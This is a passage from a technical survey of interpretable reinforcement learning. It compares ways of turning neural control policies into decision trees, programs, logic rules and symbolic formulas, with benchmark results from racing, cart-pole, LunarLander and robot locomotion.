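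Kohler and colleagues found a reformulation that is guaranteed to work for classification, where an answer doesn't affect which example comes next. They left open the case of control tasks, where actions affect the next state. Tables also don't scale far. With *d* features, *p* possible thresholds per question and up to *M* questions in a row, there can be as many as (2pd)^M states of knowledge. For LunarLander, with eight features, nine thresholds and five questions, that is about 62 billion.

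### Evolving the tree

Evolutionary search needs no gradients or teacher. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (2025) uses two loops. The outer loop varies the tests in a population of trees and keeps the strong trees for the next generation. In the inner loop, each leaf starts with a random value between −1 and 1 for every action, and Q-learning updates these values as the tree acts. Evolution therefore only has to find a useful way to divide up the states.

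According to *SMOSE* (2024), trees that Custode and Iacca evolved in this way performed about as well as state-of-the-art opaque methods on several simple benchmarks. Shahnazari and colleagues write that the two later extended the approach to continuous actions by evolving trees and actions together.

The main drawback of evolving trees is the number of episodes required, because every candidate has to learn its own leaf values. A population of 100 trees, evolved for 100 generations with 100 episodes each, would need a million episodes. Custode and Iacca have since reduced this number by borrowing ideas from social learning. Evolution suits fast simulators and small policies, such as Shahnazari and colleagues' two-condition rule for cart-pole.

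### Trees from recorded data

Sometimes only a log of past behaviour is available, with no teacher to query or simulator to train in. In a bachelor's thesis, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) fitted CART trees to recorded data from three simulated robots. The tree predicts the recorded action from the state, the time step and the *return-to-go*, the reward collected from that point to the end of the episode. To run the tree, someone sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it comes in.

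Small trees did badly. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the average scores over nine datasets were:

| Size limit | Score |
|---|---|
| Depth 3 or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| Depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| Depth 20 and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Depth 30, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| Ensemble of 1,000 trees | 76.8 |

Fitting a separate tree for each motor raised the third score to 38.1, but each tree could have 1,024 leaves, so the whole policy could be several times larger.

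The trees' performance also varied unpredictably with the target return. In one run with a hopping robot, lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut the same tree's score from 113.5 to 58.6. The reported scores use the best target for each run, which Polenciuc found by trying many targets in the simulator. Someone with only logged data couldn't do that and should expect lower scores.

### When to choose which

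If a good teacher already exists, distillation is the natural starting point, because a tree takes minutes to fit and its return can be compared with the teacher's. If the tree earns nearly as much as the teacher, there is little left for direct training to improve, unless the teacher itself is poor. If the tree earns much less, a larger tree or additional inputs may fix the problem with less effort than a new training method.

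Direct training becomes more attractive when the size limit is strict. The clearest gains over VIPER came at eight leaves, with a solver that could search thoroughly. At 16 leaves, DTPO did better than VIPER on some tasks but worse on more, so with a gradient method it is worth also fitting a distilled tree of the same size and keeping whichever gets the higher return on fresh episodes.

An exact solver such as OMDT is generally preferable when there is a complete model of the environment with at most a few thousand states. If OMDT stops before finishing, its upper bound still shows how much a better tree of the same size could gain. For larger models, it makes sense to distil first and then shrink the tree with dtPaynt. If only logged data is available, a readable tree for a complicated robot is probably not achievable, although one may be possible for a simpler task.

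If the network will stay in use and someone has to explain it, the tree has to be distilled from it. A tree trained on reward alone contains no information about the network, however well the tree performs. In the grid above, an auditor who used the tree that reaches the goal to predict the teacher's actions would be wrong in three of the seven squares, including the first.

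## Searching for a program with the network as guide

The student can also be a *programmatic policy*, which is written in a small programming language and can do arithmetic and refer to earlier sensor readings. This greatly increases the number of possible students, and no algorithm finds a program as quickly as CART builds a tree. Many methods therefore use a neural network to narrow the search.

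### A policy language and a sketch

Verma and colleagues searched for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The car has 29 sensors, and the program controls the accelerator and steering. Their policy language contains constants, arithmetic and two operations on past readings. "Peek" looks up a sensor's value at a given step, and "fold" combines recent values, for example by adding them up.

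This language allows so many programs that one picked at random will almost never complete a lap. The designer therefore supplies a *sketch*, a grammar that permits only programs of a certain shape. The TORCS sketch requires a program that switches between PID controllers, but leaves open when to switch and which constants to use.

A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller is a standard engineering device that keeps a measured quantity *x* near a target. If the error *e* is the target minus *x*, its output is

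$$c_1 e_t + c_2 \sum_{i=t-4}^{t} e_i + c_3\,(x_{t-1} - x_t)$$

The first term responds to the current error and the second to errors that persist over the last five readings. The third counteracts rapid changes. In words, the sketch is:

```
controller = a PID formula for one sensor, constants unknown
condition  = (weighted sum of sensors) > 0,
             or two conditions joined by "and" or "or"
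program    = controller,
             or: if condition then program else program
```

For Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks, the search found this accelerator program, in slightly condensed form:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40

accelerate = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
           + 0.01 * (sum of target - rpm over the last 5 readings)
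           + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

"rpm" is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the track position is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges. The program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 elsewhere. If the car is off centre and the engine has held steady at 0.35, the first term is 0.199, the second 0.0025 and the third 0, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed had just risen by 0.01, the third term would subtract 0.49.

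The steering program is a single PID controller that aims for a track position of 0. The two programs together use two of the 29 sensors, and neither has any information about the road ahead.

### The search step by step

Verma and colleagues call their method neurally directed program search (NDPS). Its teacher is a network trained with DDPG, a policy-gradient method for continuous actions.

```
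histories = sensor readings and actions from one lap by the network
pool      = programs from the sketch, constants fitted to histories
program   = the member of the pool with the highest reward
repeat:
    drive a lap with program
    label its readings with the network's actions, add to histories
    list templates that resemble program
    fit the constants of each template
    program = the fitted template closest to the network
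until the reward stops rising
return the last program before that
```

A template is a program with blanks in place of its numbers. To find templates that resemble the current program, the method blanks out its constants, deletes some of its parts and regrows them by the rules of the sketch, trying shorter versions first. The distance between a program and the network is the sum of the differences between their actions over all recorded histories *H*:

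$$d = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert \text{program}(h) - \text{network}(h) \rVert$$

Bayesian optimization sets the program's constants. It tries a few settings, statistically estimates how the distance depends on the constants, and uses the estimate to choose the next setting.

The search minimizes the distance between the program's actions and the network's instead of maximizing reward directly, because reward changes erratically from one program to the next. Reward still determines where the search starts and when it stops. As in DAgger, the training data include laps driven by the program itself.

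Bayesian optimization did less well when only a few actions were possible. On a 200-step version of cart-pole, a program with constants chosen by Bayesian optimization scored 143, one with constants chosen by a constraint solver scored 183, and the network scored 198. The solver did not scale to continuous actions, so the researchers could not use it for racing.

A longer search can make the program harder to read for little benefit. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) copied a network that swings a pendulum upright. After four rounds, the search had a short program that worked. After 56 rounds, the program contained 121 function calls and arguments and performed only slightly better. Even the short program takes some untangling:

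$$\text{torque} = \sin\theta \cdot \cos\!\big(\exp(\text{sign}(\omega - 1 + \exp(\cos\theta)^2))\big)$$

Here θ is the angle and ω is the angular velocity. The sign is always 1 or −1, except in exact ties, so the outer cosine can only be −0.91 or 0.93. The formula therefore acts as an "if" that chooses between −0.91 sin θ and 0.93 sin θ.

### Lap times on the training tracks

Verma and colleagues compared the full method with versions that each lacked one part. A dash means that twelve hours of search found no program that could complete the race.

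| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.3 | 1:49.7 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.6 | 2:38.9 |
| Program without "if" | 1:01.6 | 2:45.1 |
| Search without the network | 2:07.1 | – |
| Search without the student's own laps | – | – |
| Search without the sketch | – | – |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. The search needed both the sketch and the student's laps to succeed on either track. Without the network, it still found a program for the easier track, but that program was very slow.

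Switching between controllers saved six seconds on Aalborg but only 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1. The researchers say they prefer the program with fewer "if" statements when lap times are within a second of each other. Their published program for CG-Speedway-1 nevertheless contains an "if" statement that has almost no effect, probably because the main search never found the simpler program with equally good constants.

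The programs also steered more smoothly. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. When the two sensors the program relies on failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

### Unseen tracks, and whether programs generalize better

Verma and colleagues then tested the drivers on four tracks not used in training. The program finished all four, and the network crashed on every one. On Ruudskogen, the network covered an average of 3,232 metres before crashing, just short of one lap. The researchers took this as evidence that programs transfer more easily to new environments than networks do.

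Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs transferred because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with the reward

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where *V* is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and *d* is its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 halves the reward for speed along the track and leaves the penalties for straying unchanged. The last column shows how many of the networks that had learned the training track also finished the new one:

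| Unseen track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG Track 2 | 1:40.6 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51.6 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16.7 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19.8 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Success rates on unseen tracks were therefore between 69% and 100%. Only 13 of 30 networks learned CG-Speedway-1 and only four of 15 learned Aalborg, but a developer can easily discard the networks that fail on the training track.

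The Aalborg results support the explanation. The cautious networks were faster than the program on Aalborg, with a lap time of 2:24, and on both unseen tracks. The programs' constants also fit the explanation, since the target engine speed is 0.40 to 0.44 in the Aalborg program and 0.60 to 0.64 in the CG-Speedway-1 program. On CG-Speedway-1, however, the cautious networks took 1:17, compared with the program's 1:01.6, and some of them still crashed on the new tracks, so slow driving can't be the whole explanation there. Another likely reason is that the program ignores 27 of the 29 sensors, so it can't learn habits that depend on them.

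### Training the network and the program in turn

A fixed teacher may behave in ways that no program in the language can copy. PROPEL, the method of Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, reduces this representation gap by training both together. The network only adds a correction to the program's action:

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

Here π is the program, *f* is the network and λ is a small number that limits the correction. In each round, DDPG trains *f* to improve the reward while the program stays fixed. A DAgger loop then fits a new program to the combined policy *h*. Because *h* stays near the current program, the new program is more likely to match it. PROPEL works only with continuous actions because it has to add the outputs of the program and the network.

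The researchers trained each method 25 times per track. The table gives median lap times in seconds and the share of runs that crashed:

| Method | E-Road | Aalborg | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 89.7 (28%) | 101.1 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| NDPS program | 126.8 (28%) | 163.3 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 119.2 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 256.6 (16%) |
| VIPER tree | 87.5 (28%) | 110.6 (40%) | crashed (92%) |
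| PROPEL tree | 79.4 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the network on every track, which suggests that a policy copied from a failing network also fails. Part of PROPEL's advantage comes from its starting point, a simple hand-written PID controller that never crashed but took 323 seconds to lap E-Road. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

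The paper also proves that the programs from *T* rounds cost more on average than the best program in the language by at most a constant times

$$\beta + \sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon + 1/T}$$

Here ε is the error in fitting the program to the combined policy, and σ and β measure the noise and bias in the network's gradient estimates. The errors don't build up from round to round. But the proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, an assumption that real control problems rarely satisfy.

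Verma and colleagues also tested the programs and networks from each of five tracks on the other four. Most of PROPEL's programs finished in ten of these 20 combinations, and most of the networks finished in two. But eight of the combinations involved networks that usually couldn't complete the track they were trained on. In the other 12, the count was five to two, so the programs still did better, but by less than the 2018 results suggested.

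### Search without a pre-trained teacher

Other methods don't use a pre-trained network. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) explains that Qiu and Zhu's π-PRL makes the program itself trainable by gradient descent. π-PRL replaces each "if" with a sigmoid, as in a soft decision tree, and gives weights to alternative program structures. Training alternates between adjusting these weights and adjusting the program's constants. At the end, the method keeps the structure with the largest weights and adjusts the constants again. There is no representation gap because there is no teacher, but training has to evaluate every branch, so each additional level doubles the work. The programs in the experiments were six levels deep.

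In *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) use networks to fill the gaps in unfinished programs and estimate which ones are worth completing. They tested this on classifying recorded behaviour rather than on control.

LEAPS, a system by Trivedi and colleagues, writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The language includes loops and tests such as whether the next cell is clear. LEAPS first generates random programs and trains a network to compress each one into a list of numbers and reconstruct it. Extra terms in the training loss encourage programs that behave alike to have similar lists. For a new task, LEAPS picks lists, turns them into programs, runs them, and picks new lists close to those that produced the best programs.

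Trivedi and colleagues found that these programs transferred to 100-by-100 grids better than networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small network whose only inputs were its own last action and what the programs could test, namely the cells around the robot. The last action matters because a robot climbing a staircase can see the same surroundings as one going down. This network got a perfect score on both small and large grids in four of five tasks. LEAPS did so in two of those four, and scored 0.21 and 0.45 on the large grids of the other two. Both failed almost completely on the large version of the fifth task.

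Inala and colleagues represent a policy as a *state machine*, which is in one of several modes at a time and switches between them when certain conditions hold. To leave a tight parking space, for example, a car drives forward and left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then switches to a mode that reverses to the right. It alternates between these modes until it is clear, then switches to a third mode to straighten out. The current mode acts as a simple memory. As in PROPEL, the teacher adapts to the student. The teacher looks for sequences of actions that earn a high return but stay close to what the current state machine would do. The student then groups these actions into modes and searches for the switching conditions.

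Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on this task and tested them in tighter spaces. Two state machines succeeded from all 100 starting positions, and none of the networks did, but average success rates were similar, at 16% for the state machines and 18% for the networks. In the original spaces, the networks had succeeded 86% of the time and the state machines 26%, so the networks' success rate fell far more when the task changed.

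Rajabpour and colleagues propose a maze with wide corridors to show where programs should have a real advantage. Following a wall no longer works there, and the agent has to remember where it has been. A program written by a language model solved mazes of every size tested, while a recurrent network scored about 0.1 out of 1. But the program uses a full map and the goal's position, although the task as they describe it lets the agent see only neighbouring cells. If the network saw only those cells, the comparison has the same flaw they found in earlier work.

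### Reading a tree out of a small network

Sometimes no search is necessary, because a ReLU network is already equivalent to an oblique tree. Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula. Orfanos turns each unit into a test of whether it is on, and puts the corresponding linear formula in each leaf.

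In one of his examples, a network has two inputs and three hidden units:

$$z_1 = -2.7x_1 - 0.8x_2 - 0.4$$
$$z_2 = 0.2x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.6$$
$$z_3 = x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 1.2$$

The output is −2 × the first unit − 2.4 × the second + 1.2 × the third + 1.4. For the input (0.5, −0.5), the values of *z* are −1.35, −0.3 and 1.75, so only the third unit is on. The formula in that leaf is therefore

$$1.2z_3 + 1.4 = 1.2x_1 - 0.12x_2 + 2.84$$

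which gives 3.5, exactly the network's output.

The tree agrees with the network on every input, but *n* hidden units can produce up to 2ⁿ paths. Six units give at most 64 paths, while the teacher network that Verma and colleagues used for TORCS had three layers of 600 units. Orfanos therefore trains small networks from the start. For larger ones, he removes paths that never occur when the policy runs, since networks tend to use far fewer combinations of units than are possible.

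His other method, AugTree, gives CART the values from the teacher's first hidden layer as additional inputs. Each value is a weighted sum of the original inputs, so CART can build slanted tests without searching for the weights. A simplified AugTree policy for LunarLander averaged 246.8, well above the landing threshold of 200.

### A policy as a Prolog program

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* rewrites policies in Prolog, a language whose programs are lists of logical rules. A rule can contain a variable, so "move in direction D if D leads to the key" covers all four directions. The method records the teacher's actions and adds rules one at a time, favouring those that apply to many states and usually match the teacher. The first rule that applies determines the action.

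In the DoorKey task, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One program for this task, put into words, is:

```
there is a path to the goal        -> follow it
facing the key                     -> pick it up
facing the door, carrying the key  -> open or close the door
facing the door                    -> open or close the door
there is a path to the key         -> follow it
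there is a path to the door        -> follow it
the cell ahead is blocked          -> turn right
otherwise                          -> open or close
```

The strategy is clear at a glance, although the third rule is redundant because the fourth takes the same action in every case the third covers.

All students learned from a teacher trained on an 8 × 8 grid, and were then tested on other sizes without further training. These are average returns over 15 runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter:

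| Policy | 8 × 8 | 6 × 6 | 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, same inputs as Prolog | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| CART tree, grid coordinates | 0.612 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The paper concludes that relations between objects made the policy transferable, and that it didn't matter whether the student was a tree or a logic program. This agrees with Rajabpour and colleagues' finding that the choice of inputs explained much of the apparent advantage of programs. The network also transferred well. But the successful students also had a built-in route planner that the coordinate trees lacked, because the test "there is a path to the key" runs a hand-written shortest-path search.

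The method can also improve on its teacher. In a smaller key-and-door task with 16,944 states, a computer can calculate every policy's return exactly. After copying the teacher, the method tries adding, deleting and reordering rules, and keeps a change only if the return rises. In 15 runs with teachers whose training had stopped early, the copied programs were worse than the teacher in ten. After at most two edits, all 15 were better than the teacher, and 14 were optimal. The edited programs agreed with the teacher only about 71% of the time, so they explained the network poorly even though they were good replacements for it.

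The exact calculations also show how loose a guarantee based on agreement can be. If student and teacher disagree in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, with later visits discounted, a standard bound on the difference in return is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. For the fully trained teachers, ε was about 0.05, R_max 0.99 and γ 0.99, which gives a bound of about 990 in a task where the best possible return is 0.81. Adding up what each disagreement actually costs or gains gives 0.073, which was the true difference, in the student's favour.

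Relations help little when the inputs are a few physical quantities. On cart-pole, the Prolog rules could only compare numbers with thresholds, and they got lower returns than CART and VIPER trees in all 15 runs. If thresholds divide each of *d* inputs into *B* intervals, a slanted boundary passes through roughly B^(d−1) of the cells, while the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/B. With ten intervals, the boundary passes through about ten cells for two inputs and 1,000 for cart-pole's four.

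## Fitting closed-form control laws by symbolic regression

A *closed-form control law* is a formula that computes the action from the state with ordinary operations such as addition, multiplication and sines. An engineer would usually write an equation like this to balance a pole, rather than a list of threshold tests. Formulas suit continuous actions because their output can change gradually with the state, while the output of a tree with constant leaves changes in steps.

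### A tree that balances the pole but never settles

Al-Tamari and Kadour observed the effect of constant leaves in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026). Their task is a version of cart-pole in which the agent can push with any force from −3 to 3. The teacher is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the student is a tree at most seven levels deep. One of the tree's inputs is a weighted sum that they call pole urgency,

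$$\text{urgency} = \theta + K_d\,\omega$$

where θ is the angle, ω is the angular velocity and K_d is a constant. A single test on this input gives a slanted boundary. They also added random noise to the teacher's actions during data collection, so that the examples would include recoveries from near-falls.

The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the teacher network did. But the tree's force switched direction rapidly, while the network's force changed smoothly. A smooth controller pushes less as the pole nears upright. A leaf applies the same force throughout its region, so it pushes the pole past upright, where another leaf pushes it back. The switching doesn't affect the return, because the reward depends only on the pole staying up. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that it could cause severe wear in real hardware, and suggest smoothing the tree's output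 with a filter. A filter also delays the response, so the return would need to be measured again.

### From recorded actions to a formula

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a set of data. It finds both the formula's structure and its constants, whereas ordinary regression fits only the constants of a structure chosen in advance.

Suppose a network balances a pendulum upright using a motor at the hinge. Angles and torques are positive to the right, and the recorded data include these four states:

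| Angle θ | Angular velocity ω | Teacher's torque |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.98 |
| 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The search stores each formula as an *expression tree*, in which the inner nodes are operations and the leaves are inputs or constants. The tree for u = −10θ − 2ω has seven nodes:

```
          +
        /   \
       ×     ×
      / \   / \
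   -10   θ -2  ω
```

Suppose the search scores each formula by its mean squared error plus 0.001 per node, and lower is better. The best formula of the form u = kθ is u = −6.3θ, which has three nodes and an error of 0.099, so it scores 0.102. The seven-node formula has an error of about 0.0002 and scores 0.007. A 15-node formula would score at least 0.015 even if it fitted perfectly, so the search keeps the seven-node formula.

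The result is easy to interpret. The first term pushes the pendulum back towards upright, as a spring would, and the second slows it down, as friction would. The constants show that the controller responds to a velocity of 0.5 as strongly as to a lean of 0.1.

Because the size of the penalty is arbitrary, many programs keep the best formula of each length and choose between them at the end. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distilled agents that speed up a calculation in algebra, used the default rule of the package SymbolicRegression.jl. The rule discards any formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest, then picks the remaining formula with the largest proportional drop in error per unit of added length.

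### Genetic programming, and why copying actions can fail

Testing every possible formula would take too long, so *genetic programming* starts with a population of random formulas, keeps the better ones and combines them by swapping branches of their expression trees. For example, swapping the 3 in −10θ + 3 with the −2ω in θ × (−2ω) produces −10θ − 2ω and 3θ. It also mutates formulas by making small random changes to their constants.

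Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, used this method to obtain controllers from recorded data. They measured a formula's complexity by giving each operation a weight, with 1 for an addition, 2 for a division, 4 for a hyperbolic tangent and 5 for an "if". The experts who will read the formulas can change these weights to match what they find difficult.

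One study first trained networks to predict how each system responds to an action, then used them as a simulator. It evolved some formulas to match the actions of a neural policy and others to earn a high return in the simulator. Finally, it tested all the formulas on the true dynamics.

Copying the neural policy and evolving formulas for return both worked on mountain car. Even the rule "force = velocity", which always pushes the way the car is already moving, got it up the hill. On cart-pole, the copied formulas did worse than the evolved ones at almost every level of complexity, and their results varied more. The last task imitates an industrial plant with three controls, delayed effects and noise. Copying failed completely there, while evolved formulas with a complexity of 11 or more beat the neural policy, whose complexity on the same scale was 43,617. Hein and colleagues think the neural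 policy had learned to exploit errors in the simulator, which simple formulas were less able to do.

They suggest that the copied formulas did badly on cart-pole because the network's output was highly nonlinear and so hard to fit. But the fit gave critical states no extra weight, and the training data came only from the neural policy's own trajectories. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the poor performance was due to the formulas and how much to behaviour cloning.

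*Kozax* (2025), which presents a software package for genetic programming, also recommends evolving formulas directly on the task, because distillation can lose information and depends on the quality of the teacher. Its formulas consistently solved acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. But the experiment used only the sign of each formula's output, so it did not test smooth control.

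### A network that writes formulas

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) introduced deep symbolic policy, which replaces random variation with a recurrent network that writes a formula one symbol at a time. It would write the pendulum law as "+, ×, −10, θ, ×, −2, ω", with each operation before its inputs. Each finished formula controls the agent for some episodes, and its average return is the reward for training the network. Training concentrates on the best formulas in each batch because the aim is to find one excellent formula rather than many decent ones. A separate step then refines the constants.

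Tasks with several actions need an additional step. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has three motors. With 1,000 candidate formulas for each, there would be a billion combinations, and one bad formula could make the robot fall even if the other two were good. The method therefore starts with a trained network controlling all three. It finds a formula for the first motor while the network controls the others, fixes that formula, and moves on to the second and then the third. This reduces the search from a billion combinations to 3,000 candidates. The network keeps the robot upright during the search, but the formulas don't have to copy it, because the search selects them by return.

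### Training the formula by gradient descent

*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ESPL, a method that does not need a trained network to start from. ESPL builds a network whose units compute operations such as sines, exponentials and products, and whose weights become the constants of the formula. During training, it randomly switches each connection on or off according to a probability. It adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, using the straight-through estimator, and penalizes their sum until few connections remain. When Guo and colleagues penalized the size of the weights instead, the score on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, fell from 309 to 7.

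The table compares ESPL with deep symbolic policy, with the best of seven kinds of neural policy, and with formulas fitted to a network's recorded actions. Formula lengths are in brackets.

| Task | Best network | Copied formula | Deep symbolic policy | ESPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 212 | 1,000 (3) | 1,000 (3) |
| MountainCar | 95.4 | 95.2 | 99.1 (4) | 94.0 (6) |
| Pendulum | −145 | −1,207 | −155 (8) | −152 (7) |
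| Double pendulum | 9,360 | 637 | 9,150 (1) | 9,360 (15) |
| Pendulum swing-up | 893 | −19 | 892 (19) | 890 (13) |
| LunarLander | 277 | 56 | 261 (6.5) | 284 (16.5) |
| Hopper | 2,744 | 47 | 2,122 (12) | 2,442 (24.6) |
| BipedalWalker | 314 | −111 | 312 (12.5) | 309 (17) |

Copying worked only on MountainCar, which agrees with Hein and colleagues' results. These copies, too, came from behaviour cloning.

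The lengths are averages per action and appear to leave out constant multipliers. ESPL's cart-pole law, 17.17θ + 1.2ω, counts as 3, although its expression tree has seven nodes. ESPL's formulas average 12.9, more than 50% longer than deep symbolic policy's 8.3, though Guo and colleagues call them only slightly longer.

ESPL's main advantage is speed. It needed 500 episodes for each of the first five tasks, compared with two million for deep symbolic policy. On the three harder tasks, it needed 130 to 400 times fewer episodes.

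Its formula for LunarLander's main engine is

$$a = (0.14 - 2.57v)\,(0.48 - 0.68\log(0.5h)) - 1.44$$

where *h* is the height and *v* is the vertical velocity, negative when the craft is falling. The engine fires when *a* is positive. At a velocity of −0.5, the formula gives −0.41 at a height of 1.4 and 0.59 at a height of 0.5. The craft therefore falls freely at first and brakes near the ground.

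The formulas for Hopper are much harder to follow. One is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both contain the exponential of a product of two sums. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability declines as tasks get harder.

Printed formulas can also be misleading. To keep training stable, ESPL's division returns 0 whenever the denominator is below a small positive limit. One BipedalWalker formula divides by 3.26*d* − 1.45, where *d* is a distance reading. If the final policy still uses this division rule, the fraction equals 0 when *d* is below about 0.44, but the printed formula doesn't show this.

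ESPL can't use images directly. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) predicts object coordinates from images, then applies a similar formula network to them. It uses a neural policy to guide training, because the formula network may not explore well by itself.

### Choosing terms from a fixed dictionary

SINDy-RL avoids the search over structures. The user lists candidate functions f_1, f_2 and so on, and the policy is a weighted sum of them:

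$$u(x) = \sum_j c_j\,f_j(x)$$

For the pendulum above, the list could contain every product of θ and ω up to the third degree, ten functions including the constant. Linear regression fits the coefficients to the teacher's actions. The method then deletes the terms with small coefficients, fits the rest again, and repeats. With enough data, it should end with −10θ − 2ω.

In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) copied a 4,674-parameter network that swings a pole up from hanging and balances it. The copy was a cubic polynomial with at most 55 coefficients. The two policies performed comparably, and the polynomial's control was smoother. The polynomial is small enough for a cheap chip, but if most of the 55 terms remain, a person would struggle to predict its output.

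Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, also distilled a neural network policy that steadies the flow of a fluid around three cylinders by rotating them. The resulting polynomial had 66 terms, while the network had over 5,000 parameters. They trained the network on one type of flow and tested both policies on more chaotic flows. In long tests, the polynomial consistently received higher reward than the network.

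With a single cylinder, the copy did much worse, reducing drag by 3.7% compared with the network's 8.7%. This network almost always rotated the cylinder at the maximum rate in one direction or the other. A polynomial can't switch so abruptly, so the copy applied too little control over a wide range of states and then drifted into states that were rare in its training data. A decision tree with constant leaves would have suited this network better, although the boundary between the network's two actions is curved.

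Another option is to change the teacher. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) regulates a network's smoothness during training so that genetic programming can fit it more closely. That work concerns ordinary regression, but in control a smoother teacher might get less reward, and the reward model that Zolman and colleagues learned for the cylinder suggests that fast rotation reduces the drag.

Dictionaries also grow quickly. With *n* inputs and products up to degree *d*, the number of terms is

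$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

A quadratic polynomial in ten inputs has 66 terms. For HalfCheetah, a cubic polynomial in the 17 inputs has 1,140 terms for each of the six motors, and a quadratic in the 318 sensor readings of one of the airflow tasks would have 51,040. Zolman and colleagues therefore first compress the readings into a few weighted combinations. This makes the regression manageable, but the formula's inputs are then mixtures of sensor readings with no obvious names.

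### Starting from what people already know

Two 2026 studies made the search easier by using human knowledge. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) distilled a network that decides how many shares a trader should hold to offset the risk of an option. The Black–Scholes model already gives a standard answer, called delta, so the study fitted only a correction to it:

$$\text{holding} = \text{delta} + g(m, \tau, \sigma), \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

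Here *m* compares the share's forward price with the option's strike price, τ is the time left and σ is the volatility implied by market prices. An analyst who trusts the standard model only has to examine *g*. In tests on years not used for fitting, the formulas often kept the network's advantage over Black–Scholes and sometimes increased it, but they weren't better than the network on every measure.

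In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. The researchers studied the network's choices, wrote a formula by hand and tuned it with standard software. Both the handwritten and the tuned formula beat all existing baselines on problems of size up to 40,000. When a network's behaviour follows a simple pattern, a person may be able to find it without symbolic regression.

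### Many joints and contact with the ground

Policies for walking robots are much harder to distill. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, distilled networks that make a simulated four-legged robot walk, trot, pace and bound. They used a form of DAgger in which the teacher took every action at first and only every eighth action by the end.

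The formulas explained 66% to 73% of the variation in the teacher's actions. They worked well when the network took every second action, but performance fell sharply as the network took fewer. Without the network, the robot completed at most a couple of gait cycles. Acero and Li think a longer search might help, although it would take a lot of time. They didn't analyse the formulas, which had up to 90 terms, partly because the formulas performed so badly.

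Contact with the ground may be part of the problem. The right action can change suddenly when a foot lands, and the search could only use smooth operations such as sines and products. The students that succeeded can represent sudden changes. One kind was a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and the other was an additive model,

$$u(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(x_i, x_j)$$

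in which each *f* is a lookup table for one or two inputs. Both kinds explained at least 95% of the variation and walked without help, but they also had far more adjustable numbers than the formulas.

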